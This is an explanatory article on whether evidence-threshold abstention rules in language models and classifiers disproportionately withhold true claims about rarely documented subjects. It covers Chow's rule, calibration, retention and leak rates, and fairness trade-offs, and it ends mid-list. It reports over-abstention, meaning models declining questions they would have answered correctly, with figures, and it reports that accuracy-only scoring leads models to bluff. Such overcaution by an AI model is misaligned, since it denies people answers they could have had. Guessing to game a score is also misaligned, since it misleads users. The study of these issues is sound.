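# Do evidence-based abstention rules suppress rare but true claims?

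## Abstention rules, coverage and selective accuracy

An abstention rule makes an AI system withhold an answer, or a single claim within an answer, when the evidence for it falls below a set level. Engineers use such rules to reduce errors. For example, a medical classifier may pass an unclear scan to a doctor, and a chatbot may reply "I don't know" instead of inventing a date of birth. C. K. Chow worked out the basic mathematics in papers on pattern recognition published in 1957 and 1970. Interest has revived with language models, the systems behind chatbots, which sometimes produce fluent but false statements.

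Some of the claims that an abstention rule withholds are true, and the rule may withhold true claims more often when few sources support them. Thousands of documents support a true claim about a famous battle, while a true claim about a village council may appear in only one set of minutes. If the rule selects claims by evidence, it could withhold the claim about the council first and still accept a popular falsehood because many sources repeat it. Whether this happens depends on what the rule measures and where its threshold is set.

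### The parts of a rule

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives the standard definition of a selective classifier. A predictor h produces a prediction h(x) from an input x, and a second function g assigns that prediction a score. The system outputs h(x) if the score is at least a threshold τ, and otherwise abstains. For a system that makes claims, h(x) is the candidate claim, which the system would make if there were no abstention rule, and g is the evidence score. The definition does not include the truth of the claim, which is unknown when the system decides, so the score serves as a proxy for it.

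Language models mostly use three kinds of evidence score. Model confidence is a probability the model produces, such as the one it gives to the words of its answer, or to the word "True" when prompted to judge whether the answer is correct. Agreement among repeated answers is how closely the model's answers match in meaning when the system asks it the same question several times. Support in documents is how strongly retrieved passages back up the claim.

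*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to expect a prediction to fail. One is ambiguity, where the model has not captured the relation between input and answer. The other is novelty, where the input is too unlike the training data. Novelty bears directly on rare subjects, because a rule that abstains on novelty withholds a prediction when its subject is unfamiliar, whether or not the prediction is right.

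Developers can also train abstention into the model, for example by rewarding correct answers, giving nothing for abstentions and punishing errors, but then there is no external threshold to adjust. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that retraining one such model with different rewards for abstaining hardly changed how often it answered. An external threshold is easier to adjust, and easier to study because the model still produces the claim that the rule withholds.

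Chatbots also decline to answer for reasons unrelated to evidence. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, distinguishes three grounds for abstaining: the question (it may be ambiguous, or beyond what anyone could know), the model's knowledge (its confidence may be too low) and human values (an answer might endanger someone's safety or privacy). A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may be able to answer correctly, and changing its evidence threshold would not, and should not, change that refusal. Only abstention for lack of evidence is relevant to whether these rules suppress rare but true claims.

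### Coverage and selective accuracy

Coverage and selective accuracy describe how an abstention rule performs. Coverage is the share of all questions or claims on which the system does not abstain. Selective accuracy is the share of the asserted answers or claims that are true. Many papers instead report risk, which is one minus selective accuracy.

Neither coverage nor selective accuracy means much alone. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) point out in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that a system can trivially reach zero risk by rejecting everything. Zhang and colleagues give a less extreme case. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. These figures don't show which model abstains better, because the second might also reach 99% if it kept only its most confident 5%.

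Real systems differ by nearly as much. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to the rest, so its coverage was 36.8% and its selective accuracy about 43%. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, so its coverage was 97.4% and its selective accuracy about 21%.

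The same experiment gives a rough idea of how many correct answers GPT-5-mini lost by abstaining. When the prompt stated that there was no penalty for errors and that the model should always guess, its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% of all questions and its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Its ordinary abstentions therefore avoided many errors, but they also lost about a quarter of the answers it could have got right. This is only an estimate, because the two runs used different prompts. Declining a question that the system would have answered correctly is called over-abstention.

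### Drawing the curve

Moving the threshold trades coverage against selective accuracy. The table below uses ten invented claims, seven of them true, ordered by evidence score.

| Claim | Evidence score | True? | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | yes | asserted | asserted | asserted |
| B | 0.94 | yes | asserted | asserted | asserted |
| C | 0.91 | yes | asserted | asserted | asserted |
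| D | 0.85 | no | withheld | asserted | asserted |
| E | 0.80 | yes | withheld | asserted | asserted |
| F | 0.74 | yes | withheld | asserted | asserted |
| G | 0.66 | no | withheld | withheld | asserted |
| H | 0.58 | yes | withheld | withheld | asserted |
| I | 0.45 | no | withheld | withheld | withheld |
| J | 0.31 | yes | withheld | withheld | withheld |
| **Coverage** | | | 30% | 60% | 80% |
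| **Selective accuracy** | | | 3 of 3 (100%) | 5 of 6 (83%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| **Risk** | | | 0% | 17% | 25% |

Each threshold τ gives one point on a plot of coverage and risk. *Knowing When Not to Answer* describes the general procedure of sweeping τ from 0 to 1, computing coverage and risk at each value, and joining the points.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) compares systems by the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, and by the risk at a fixed coverage such as 80% or 90%.

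The best possible curve depends only on how often the predictor is right. If seven in ten claims are true, a score that ranked every true claim above every false one would allow 70% coverage with no errors. Rabanser and Papernot use this perfect ordering as their benchmark. The invented score falls short of the benchmark because it ranks false claim D above four true ones. With a perfect ordering, a well-placed threshold would lose no true claims, rare or common. True claims are lost when the score ranks them too low or the threshold is higher than necessary.

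Changing the score can therefore greatly change coverage. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares two scores for the model Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test. With an average-likelihood score, the system could answer only 0.9% of questions while keeping its error rate at 10%. When the model checked its own answers, coverage at the same error rate was 46.3%.

Zhang and colleagues come closer to counting the correct answers that abstention withholds. They measured what share of the withheld answers would have been wrong, across nine combinations of model and question set. With a plain probability score, the average was 59%, so about four in ten withheld answers were right. With semantic entropy, a score based on agreement in meaning among repeated answers, the average rose to 85%, but roughly one in seven withheld answers was still right.

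None of these figures shows which true claims the rule withheld. At the table's 0.7 threshold, the rule withholds two true claims, H and J. If H and J are the only true claims about obscure subjects, the rule withholds every rare truth and no common one. If A and B are the obscure ones instead, and H and J are common knowledge, the rule keeps every rare truth. Coverage is 60% and selective accuracy 83% in both cases, and both measures also match at every other threshold, because they depend only on scores and truth values. The difference appears only when retention, the share of true candidate claims that get through, is calculated separately for rare and common subjects.

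### Where to put the threshold

Chow's rule answers this question by putting a price on each outcome. Let a correct answer cost nothing, an error cost 1 and an abstention cost c. If the probability of being right is p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p and abstaining has a cost of c. Answering is at least as good when 1 − p ≤ c, which is to say when

p ≥ 1 − c.

When p equals the threshold, answering and abstaining have the same expected loss, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) makes the system abstain. The paper gives the example of c = 0.2, which sets the threshold at 0.8. The decision depends only on whether p is above 0.8, so it is the same for p = 0.88 and p = 0.96.

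Chow's rule minimises expected cost, but it can withhold many true claims. Suppose ten claims each have a 0.7 probability of being right, with c still at 0.2. Asserting them all has an expected cost of 3, compared with 2 for withholding them all, so the rule withholds them even though about seven are true. If claims about rare subjects tend to have lower probabilities than claims about common ones, the rule will withhold more of the true claims about rare subjects, even when applied correctly.

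Using a single c may be wrong because it treats every abstention as equally harmful. Someone who fails to get a well-known fact from a chatbot can usually find it elsewhere, but someone looking for an obscure one may not be able to. The derivation allows c to vary between questions. A higher c for rare subjects would lower the threshold for them, but also lead to more errors about them.

A developer can also set a tolerable error rate, say 2%, and look for the threshold that gives the highest coverage within that limit. Another option is to use conformal methods, which set the threshold from labelled examples to give a statistical guarantee.

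### Calibration

Chow's rule compares 1 − c with a probability, so an evidence score can safely replace that probability only if it is calibrated. Kalai and colleagues explain calibration with the statistician A. P. Dawid's example of a weather forecaster. For every value of t, it should rain on about a fraction t of the days when the forecast chance of rain is t. Similarly, about 80% of claims with a score of 0.8 should be true.

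Suppose claims with a score of 0.9 are true only 70% of the time. With c = 0.2, the system asserts them at an expected loss of 0.3 each, compared with 0.2 for abstaining. If the scores are too low instead, the system withholds claims it should assert. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each class and reported better results with this method on multisensor remote-sensing images.

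Scores can also be calibrated on average but miscalibrated for a particular group. Suppose 100 claims each have a score of 0.7, and 70 of them are true. Eighty concern well-documented subjects, and 52 of those are true (65%). Twenty concern rare subjects, and 18 of those are true (90%). The score is calibrated over all 100 claims, but a threshold of 0.8 withholds all 18 true claims about rare subjects. Chow's rule would have allowed them if it had used the correct probability for their group, 0.9. Scores could also be too high for rare claims, and only data can show which error occurs in practice.

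Developers often correct calibration after training. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, did this for the language model Qwen3-14B by using 500 answers already marked right or wrong to fit a curve that turned its raw confidence into a probability. Such a correction usually stretches or compresses the confidence scale without reordering the claims. Rabanser and Papernot show that it therefore does little to improve the trade-off between accuracy and coverage. It helps a developer choose the right point on the accuracy-coverage curve, but improving that curve requires a score that ranks the claims differently.

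The results of Terven and colleagues fit this. They trained a separate component that judged the model's answers and could change their ranking, then compared it with the calibrated original score on the trivia question set TriviaQA. Averaged over two thresholds, the trained component raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among the answers given from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second question set, NQ-Open, without recalibration, it still beat the original score but did worse than always abstaining would have. A score calibrated on one population of questions may not be calibrated on another, which is a reason for caution about rules tuned mainly on common subjects.

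### Chow's rule as an exam

The same rule can take the form of a marking scheme. Give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong one. Someone whose answer has probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p)L points from giving it. This beats the 0 points for abstaining when p > L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for the penalty:

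L = t/(1 − t).

Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 need penalties of 1, 3 and 9. An abstention cost of c in Chow's rule corresponds to a threshold of t = 1 − c, so a cost of 0.2 gives a threshold of 0.8 and a penalty of 4. Other versions differ only in scale. Terven and colleagues score a right answer 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0, which is the same scheme multiplied by 1 − t.

With no penalty, the threshold t is zero, and any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Most tests of language models are scored this way. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that this scoring encourages models to bluff, and propose stating the threshold in the question, with an instruction that begins "Answer only if you are > t confident". Some human exams have long penalised wrong answers, as earlier versions of the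 American SAT did.

The choice of penalty can reverse a ranking. On the SimpleQA figures above, o4-mini scores 20.6 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini 16.0 without a penalty for errors. With a penalty of 1, o4-mini scores −56.2 and GPT-5-mini −4.8. Kalai and colleagues also tried stated thresholds on four leading models of early 2026 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still had negative scores and would have done better by never answering.

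## What "rare" and "disproportionately" mean

Calculating retention separately for rare and common claims requires a way to tell them apart, but researchers use "rare" to mean at least five different things. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, surveyed work on "long-tail knowledge", the usual name for information that appears infrequently in training text, and found no agreed definition.

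| What is rare | Usual measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An event | How often it happens, per year or per mile | A plane crash |
| An entity (a person, place or thing) | Mentions, links, page views or database entries | A minor cartoonist |
| A fact | Documents that mention both of the things it connects | Where a former president studied |
| A class in a dataset | Share of the training examples with that label | A species with two photographs |
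| An account of a disputed matter | Share of the sources on the matter that support it | The Sun revolves around the Earth |

### Where the five come apart

Infrequent events can be well documented. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme compared US accident figures for 2006 with phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text. Motorcycles crashed about once every 122,000 miles and planes about once every 80 million, but the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. Common facts can also be poorly documented because they are too obvious to write down. Knext, a program that extracts general claims from text, extracted the claim that a person may have eyes almost a million times, and the claim that a person may have a spleen fewer than 1,600 times.

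This mismatch between the world and what people write about it is called reporting bias. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) describes it as a core difficulty for models that learn from text what is plausible. But Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models such as PaLM and GPT-3 for the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large models overcome some kinds of reporting bias.

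A rare event can be famous. *The Chronicles of RIDIC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) ranked 3,706 natural disasters by the readership of their Wikipedia articles. Twenty of them, including the 1958 megatsunami in Lituya Bay, Alaska, drew a third of all the readers. An abstention rule that relies on mentions is unlikely to withhold the basic facts about that megatsunami, even though such waves are rare.

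Which entities count as rare depends on the measure. In *Think Before You Link*, Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig (2026) tried 15 measures on a test in which a model matches names in captioned images to Wikipedia entries. The measures included the length of an entity's article, the number of languages with an article on it, and the number of statements about it in Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. For each measure, they took the lowest-scoring 5% of entities. On average, two of these sets shared only 37% of their members, and some pairs shared as little as 10%. For example, India's 2016 withdrawal of banknotes has a rich article but sparse structured data, while the Muttahida Qaumi Movement, a Pakistani political party, has a thin English article but dense structured data.

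The choice of measure matters because models fail on entities that are rare by either measure. The leading earlier system got 81.1% right on the whole test, but its accuracy fell by 37.7 percentage points on the entities with the fewest page views and by 37.0 points on those with the fewest Wikidata statements. These were largely different entities, so a developer who checks an abstention rule with only one measure could miss a loss that another would reveal. The choice of language matters too, since Braslavski and colleagues found that English and Chinese readership correlated at 0.62 for rivers but only 0.16 for disasters.

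Even a well-known entity can have facts that few documents mention. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) introduced a now-common measure of how often a fact appears in training data. For the question of where Dante was born, they count the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The count is rough. When they read one such document for each of 300 trivia questions, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. The count still predicts whether models answer correctly better than counting mentions of either entity by itself. For pairs that appeared together in fewer than five documents, the single-entity counts no longer correlated with correct answers.

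*Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (Maekawa, Iso and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of George H. W. Bush and Yale. In its data, Bush ranks above about 89% of entities by mentions, but the combination of Bush and his place of education ranks above only about 42% of such combinations. His fame can make the fact harder to find, because so many documents mention him for other reasons. A search for where he studied returned a passage about his presidential library, which is at Texas A&M University. Little-known entities can also have well-documented facts, and larger models often recalled those correctly. Sorting claims by the fame of their subject would therefore misclassify both rarely mentioned facts about famous entities and well-documented facts about little-known ones.

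How rare something is in a dataset may be unrelated to how rare it is in the world. *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021), a survey of image recognition with uneven classes, defines a class's frequency as its share of the training examples. The imbalance ratio, which is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest, runs from 10 to more than 1,000 in real datasets, according to *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification* (2026). Researchers also create imbalance on purpose. One team made the training set of ImageNet-LT, an image-recognition benchmark, by sampling a larger photo collection so that class sizes ranged from 1,280 images down to 5, a ratio of 256, according to *Long-Tailed Recognition by Mutual Information Maximization between Latent Features and Ground-Truth Labels* (2023). A class with only five images may still show an object that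 everyone knows.

Small classes may be hard to learn because other classes have many more examples, rather than because they have few themselves. *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts* (2020), which calls classes with fewer than 20 images "fewshot" and those with at least 100 "manyshot", reports that this relative imbalance is the main difficulty in large modern datasets. If that is right, results from image classifiers apply only loosely to a fact that appears in one document.

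Whether a claim is a minority account depends on what other sources say. Knext extracted 327 statements that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and 126 that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. The second claim had 28% of the mentions, which makes it a minority account even though it appeared many times. The village council decision that appears in one set of minutes has a single source and no competing account, so its share is 100%. Requiring many mentions could suppress the council decision, while requiring agreement among sources could suppress minority accounts, including any true ones.

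Disagreement among sources can also suppress the majority account. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) used a language model to check claims against retrieved passages and told it to mark a claim as neutral whenever the passages conflicted. An abstention rule built on such a checker would withhold both sides of a dispute.

The worry about abstention rules mainly concerns thinly documented facts, though little-known entities often serve as a proxy because they are easier to count. A rare claim is therefore best defined as one about something with few mentions in the relevant data. Whether a claim is rare depends on which data are used and how mentions are counted. For example, an event may be widely covered in one country's newspapers but barely appear in the English text a model learned from. Badhe and colleagues treat low frequency as necessary but not sufficient for long-tail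 knowledge, and sort such knowledge further by language, culture, specialist field and time.

### Retention, suppression and leaks

Once every candidate claim belongs to a group and has a label of true or false, three rates describe what a rule does to that group:

- Retention is the number of true candidate claims the rule lets through, divided by the number of true candidate claims.
- The suppression rate is one minus retention.
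- The leak rate is the number of false candidate claims the rule lets through, divided by the number of false candidate claims.

In the table of ten invented claims, the threshold of 0.7 let through five of the seven true claims and one of the three false ones, so overall retention was 71% and the leak rate was 33%.

Retention suits this question because it counts only true claims. Coverage within a group counts true and false claims together. If a model makes more mistakes about obscure subjects, a good rule should withhold more of its claims about them, so lower coverage of rare subjects does not by itself show that the rule suppresses rare truths.

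The denominator of retention includes only candidate claims, and many facts never become candidates. Giordano and Razniewski asked 20 models to list everything they knew about each of 500 Wikipedia subjects, then compared the lists with facts extracted from Wikipedia and the web. No model stated more than 35% of the reference facts. Decoding, the step that turns a model's probabilities into words, can also remove facts. Common methods discard the least probable continuations at each step, and Badhe and colleagues point out that these often include the right word for a rare fact.

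Suppose reliable documents record 1,000 facts about a group of small towns. A model proposes 200 of them, and an abstention rule lets 180 through. Retention is 90%, which fairly measures the rule's performance, but users receive only 18% of the facts. A developer could raise retention by making the model more reluctant to propose doubtful claims.

Facts a model never proposes are sometimes hard to distinguish from facts it withholds. The prompt in this experiment told models to return an empty list for a subject they did not know. In a separate test on ten kinds of subject, GPT-5.4 returned empty lists for 32 of 100 people, and Giordano and Razniewski suspect this was abstention rather than ignorance. Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering, also changed how many claims were produced. At low effort, Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of the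 500 subjects and stated 17.2% of the reference facts. At high effort, it returned nothing for 15 and stated 30.6%, but the share of its statements that the sources supported fell from 70.8% to 54.2%. Two retention figures for the same rule are therefore comparable only if the model produced its candidates under the same settings.

### Two comparisons

A rule suppresses rare truths disproportionately if it withholds a larger share of true claims about rare subjects than of true claims about common ones. The natural summary is the difference in retention, the share of true claims the rule lets through, but this can make a large effect look small. If retention is 98% for common truths and 94% for rare ones, the gap is only four percentage points, but the rule withholds rare truths three times as often as common ones.

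A rule can disproportionately suppress rare claims without referring to rarity. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar problem in lending and criminal justice, where a system hides its prediction from the human decision-maker if the prediction is too uncertain. The threshold is the same for everyone, but the system withholds more predictions for groups whose predictions tend to be more uncertain. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a study of tools that predict reoffending, Chouldechova (2017) calls unfair impact "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Arithmetic can likewise measure a gap in retention, but someone has to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

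The other comparison is between rare truths and common falsehoods, meaning false candidate claims about well-documented subjects. The rule should withhold a much smaller share of rare truths than of common falsehoods. If retention for rare truths is lower than the leak rate for common falsehoods, the rule is more likely to pass a false claim about a famous battle than a true one about a village council.

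Passing common falsehoods more often than rare truths would be a worse failure than passing common truths more often than rare ones, but it should be less common. Suppose a rule passes 95% of common truths, 60% of rare truths and 10% of common falsehoods. The gap between common and rare truths is large, but the rule still passes rare truths far more often than common falsehoods. If a rule instead passed rare and common truths equally often, but common falsehoods more often than either, it would favour falsehoods over truths even among common claims, and nobody would keep such a rule for long.

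Widely repeated falsehoods are a narrower group than common falsehoods, and this reasoning does not protect against them. If a model gets a famous general's birthday wrong in a way that no document does, the error is a common falsehood but not a widely repeated one, and a score based on documents should catch it. Gordon and Van Durme give an example of a widely repeated falsehood, the claim that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, which appears in many texts. A rule might retain 80% of both rare and common truths and let through few common falsehoods overall, yet still pass nearly all of the widely repeated ones. An average over common falsehoods would hide this, so widely repeated ones need a separate count.

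### Why equal accuracy and equal retention conflict

One equation connects the rates. Take N candidate claims in one group, and let π be the share that are true before the rule acts, R the retention and L the leak rate. The rule asserts NπR true claims and N(1 − π)L false ones. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds that an asserted claim is true. If A is the selective accuracy,

A / (1 − A) = π / (1 − π) × R / L.

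The odds of selective accuracy equal the prior odds of truth times the ratio of retention to the leak rate. This is a rearranged form of an equation Chouldechova used to relate the error rates of prediction tools in criminal courts.

Suppose that 90% of a model's candidate claims about common subjects are true, but only 50% of those about rare subjects are. These figures are invented, but the drop is similar in size to the one in Pengpun and colleagues' test, from 81.1% to about 43% on the least-viewed entities. Suppose also that the rule works equally well in both groups, with 90% retention and a 30% leak rate, so that R/L is 3. For common subjects, the prior odds are 9 to 1 and the final odds are 27 to 1, a selective accuracy of 96.4%. For rare subjects, the prior odds are 1 to 1 and the final odds are 3 to 1, a selective accuracy of 75%.

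Retention does not differ here, but one in four assertions about rare subjects is false. A developer might well find that unacceptable and raise the threshold for rare claims until they too are 96.4% accurate. That accuracy requires final odds of 27 to 1. Since the prior odds are even, retention must be 27 times the leak rate.

The share of rare truths that a higher threshold withholds depends on how the scores are distributed. A simple assumption is that, within each group, the scores of true and false claims follow normal distributions (bell curves) of the same width, with a higher average for true claims. Retention of 90% with a leak rate of 30% puts the two averages 1.81 standard deviations apart. Raising the threshold for rare claims until the ratio of retention to leak rate (R/L) reaches 27 then cuts the leak rate to about 1.2% and retention to about 33%. The rule now withholds 67%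 of rare truths, almost the same as the 70% of common falsehoods it withholds.

A developer could instead require the same probability of truth from every claim, as Chow's rule does. In this model, a common claim that just reaches the score threshold has an 82% chance of being true. A rare claim with the same score has only a 34% chance, because a much larger share of rare candidates are false. Requiring 82% from both groups leaves the results for common claims unchanged but keeps only 53% of true rare claims.

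| Group | Requirement | Retention | Leak rate | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | (the baseline) | 90% | 30% | 96.4% |
| Rare | Same score as common claims | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Rare | Same probability of truth | 53% | 4% | 93% |
| Rare | Same selective accuracy | 33% | 1.2% | 96.4% |

The row for equal probability shows that good calibration does not remove the gap. In an earlier example, the score was too low for rare claims, and correcting it would have let the true ones through. Here the probabilities are already right within each group and the rule applies them properly, yet it keeps 90% of true common claims and 53% of true rare ones.

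Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a general result of this kind in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Applied to claims, their theorem concerns three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, true claims have the same average score in both groups, and false claims have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the score predicts truth perfectly or the two groups have the same share of true claims. Because the theorem concerns average scores, it does not determine how large the gap in retention will be at a given threshold.

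Chouldechova analysed data from Broward County, Florida, on COMPAS, a tool used by US courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its scores were roughly calibrated for both black and white defendants, but its error rates differed between the two groups at every cut-off she examined. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, a much smaller difference than the 90% and 50% in the example above.

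It is possible for a rule to have both equal accuracy and equal retention for rare and common claims. To retain 90% of rare truths at 96.4% accuracy, the rule would have to let through only 3.3% of rare falsehoods. With the same bell curves, the average scores for rare truths and rare falsehoods would need to be 3.12 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.81 for common claims. The score would therefore have to separate true claims from false ones much better for obscure subjects than for familiar ones. That could happen if, for instance, a specialist archive covers the obscure subjects, but it would be odd to expect it in general.

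### The argument for "yes"

The case for thinking that evidence-based rules suppress rare truths has four premises:

1. Rare truths carry weaker evidence than common truths.
2. One threshold applies to all claims.
3. The score separates rare truths from rare falsehoods too poorly to compensate.
4. Some falsehoods carry strong evidence.

A rule that applies a single evidence threshold withholds rare truths more often than common ones if a larger share of the rare truths fall below the threshold. Showing that rare truths have weaker evidence on average is not enough. If common truths score about 0.95 and rare ones about 0.85, a threshold of 0.7 may withhold hardly any of either.

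Whether rare truths are less well supported than common ones also depends on the scale used to measure the evidence, so an argument about "the evidence" for rare claims is incomplete unless the score is specified. In the worked example, rare and common truths had identical raw scores, so the premise of weaker evidence was false and a single cut-off produced no gap. When the developer converted the scores into probabilities of truth, the premise became true and the gap appeared.

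Some research suggests that language models have weaker evidence about little-known entities. *TailNLG* (2026) compared entities with few Wikidata statements, such as the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel, with heavily documented ones such as London. Across the models it tested, text about the little-known entities had higher perplexity, meaning the models gave it a lower probability. This is suggestive at most, because an unusual name makes a sentence less probable even when the sentence is true and well supported.

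The assumption of a single threshold matters less than it seems to, because separate thresholds can help or hurt rare truths, depending on what the developer uses them for. The harshest row in the table comes from using a separate threshold to make rare claims as accurate as common ones.

A gap can exist even when the score separates rare truths from rare falsehoods well, but the quality of that separation determines how much accuracy would be lost by closing the gap. If the score ranks nearly all rare truths above nearly all rare falsehoods, the developer can lower the threshold for rare claims and recover the truths with little loss of accuracy. If it ranks them badly, recovering the truths also lets through many falsehoods, so the developer has to choose between withholding true claims and stating false ones.

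Only the comparison between rare truths and widely repeated falsehoods requires that some falsehoods have strong support. Those falsehoods must also pass the threshold more often than rare truths do, which depends on what the score measures. Scores that count mentions look especially vulnerable to favoring repeated falsehoods. Gordon and Van Durme recount an evaluation of 480 claims extracted by Knext, in which human judges gave higher acceptability ratings to claims found two or more times than to claims found once. Repetition beyond two mentions made little difference. These were general claims about the world, not dates or names, but if the pattern holds more widely, a rule that requires ten mentions instead of two loses rare claims and gains little accuracy.

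One can accept all of this and still object that the rule works as intended. A system should not assert a claim it cannot support, and it cannot know which of its unsupported claims are true. In the example, when the rule requires an 82% probability of truth, about one in three of the rare claims it withholds is true, so asserting them all would add about two false claims for every true one. Someone who accepts the 82% standard has no reason to object to any individual decision to withhold a claim.

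This is a good answer to the charge that each abstention is a mistake. It does not show that the losses fall evenly, and in the example they clearly do not. It also does not show that better evidence was unavailable. The minutes that record the council's decision may exist in a document the system failed to retrieve, or the model may have learned the fact but given it too low a score. In those cases the system missed support that existed, and a different score could recover the claim without lowering standards. The objection is weakest on widely repeated falsehoods. If a popular error passes because many pages copied it, the rule has failed to keep out an unsupported claim, since repeating a claim does not support it.

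The objection also assumes that a system must either assert a claim or stay silent. Sargeant and colleagues discuss a third option, showing the uncertain prediction with a warning. They argue that this is preferable to withholding it under UK discrimination law, but leave open whether it leads to better decisions. Discrimination law protects people, not facts, so their legal argument does not extend to a claim about a village council. A warning would still be useful there, because a reader who sees that the claim is doubtful can look for the council's minutes.

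## Confidence thresholds and minority groups in classifiers

The concern that one threshold can treat groups unequally comes largely from research on classifiers, which sort images or texts into fixed categories. A classifier's prediction is a candidate claim, such as "this X-ray shows fluid around the lung", and its confidence is the evidence score. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, 2020) found that a confidence threshold can raise average accuracy while widening the accuracy gaps between groups.

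The study uses five datasets in which a misleading clue usually points to the right answer. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, most of the blond people are women, so a model that judges hair colour partly by gender does well on average but badly on blond men. In the chest X-rays, the clue is a support device, often a drain that doctors insert to treat the fluid. A model that looks for the drain misses patients without one, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

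| Dataset | Task | Misleading clue | Smallest group in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is the hair blond? | Gender | Blond men: 1,387 of 162,770 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird? | Background | Waterbirds on land: 56 of 4,795 |
| CheXpert-device | Is there fluid around the lung? | Support device | Fluid but no device: 5,467 of 112,100 |
| CivilComments | Is the comment toxic? | Mention of Christianity | Toxic comments that mention it: 2,446 of 269,038 |
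| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | Words such as "never" | Sentences that follow, with such a word: 1,521 of 206,175 |

Each combination of correct label and clue formed one group. The models were trained in the ordinary way, to do well on average, and never saw the group labels. The smallest group usually had the lowest accuracy, but in MultiNLI the models did worst on neutral pairs with a negation word, which were not the smallest group. Rarity in the training data therefore doesn't fully explain the low accuracy. In all of the groups with the lowest accuracy, the clue misleads the model.

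Jones and colleagues mainly used softmax confidence, the probability a model gives to its chosen class, as the evidence score. They also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the model ten times with random parts switched off and treats a prediction as confident if its probability hardly varies. The results were similar, though slightly worse.

### Margins

The analysis rests on a quantity called the margin. For a choice between two classes, let p be the probability the model gives to the class it chose. Its confidence is

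c = ½ ln(p / (1 − p)),

which is 0 when p is 0.5 and about 1 when p is 0.88. The margin is c if the prediction is correct and −c if it is wrong. A large positive margin is a confident correct prediction, a large negative one is a confident error, and a margin near zero is a hesitant prediction of either kind.

A classifier with threshold τ withholds every prediction whose margin lies between −τ and τ. Margins are positive for correct predictions and negative for errors, so the classifier keeps correct predictions with margins of at least τ and errors with margins of −τ or below. Retention is the share of correct predictions it keeps, and the leak rate is the share of errors it keeps.

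The table below applies a threshold of 1 to three invented groups. Each group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and only the averages differ.

| Average margin | Accuracy without abstention | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Retention | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 93% | 70% | 99% | 74% | 9% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% | 38% | 26% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 38% | 18% | 22% | 45% |

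Abstention raises accuracy from 60% to 68% in the group with an average margin of 0.25, but it also withholds 62% of that group's correct predictions, compared with 26% in the group that started at 93% accuracy. The threshold still accepts the weaker group's correct predictions far more often than the stronger group's errors (38% against 9%).

In the group with a negative average margin, the model is usually wrong and often confident about it, so raising the threshold removes correct predictions faster than errors, and accuracy falls. Jones and colleagues proved this more generally for symmetric margin distributions that meet a fairly mild condition, which bell curves satisfy. For these distributions, accuracy rises with the threshold if it starts at 50% or more and falls if it starts lower.

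### What happened to the worst groups

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell. The group with the lowest initial accuracy showed three different patterns:

- On CelebA its accuracy fell. The more confident the model was about someone in this group, the more likely it was to be wrong.
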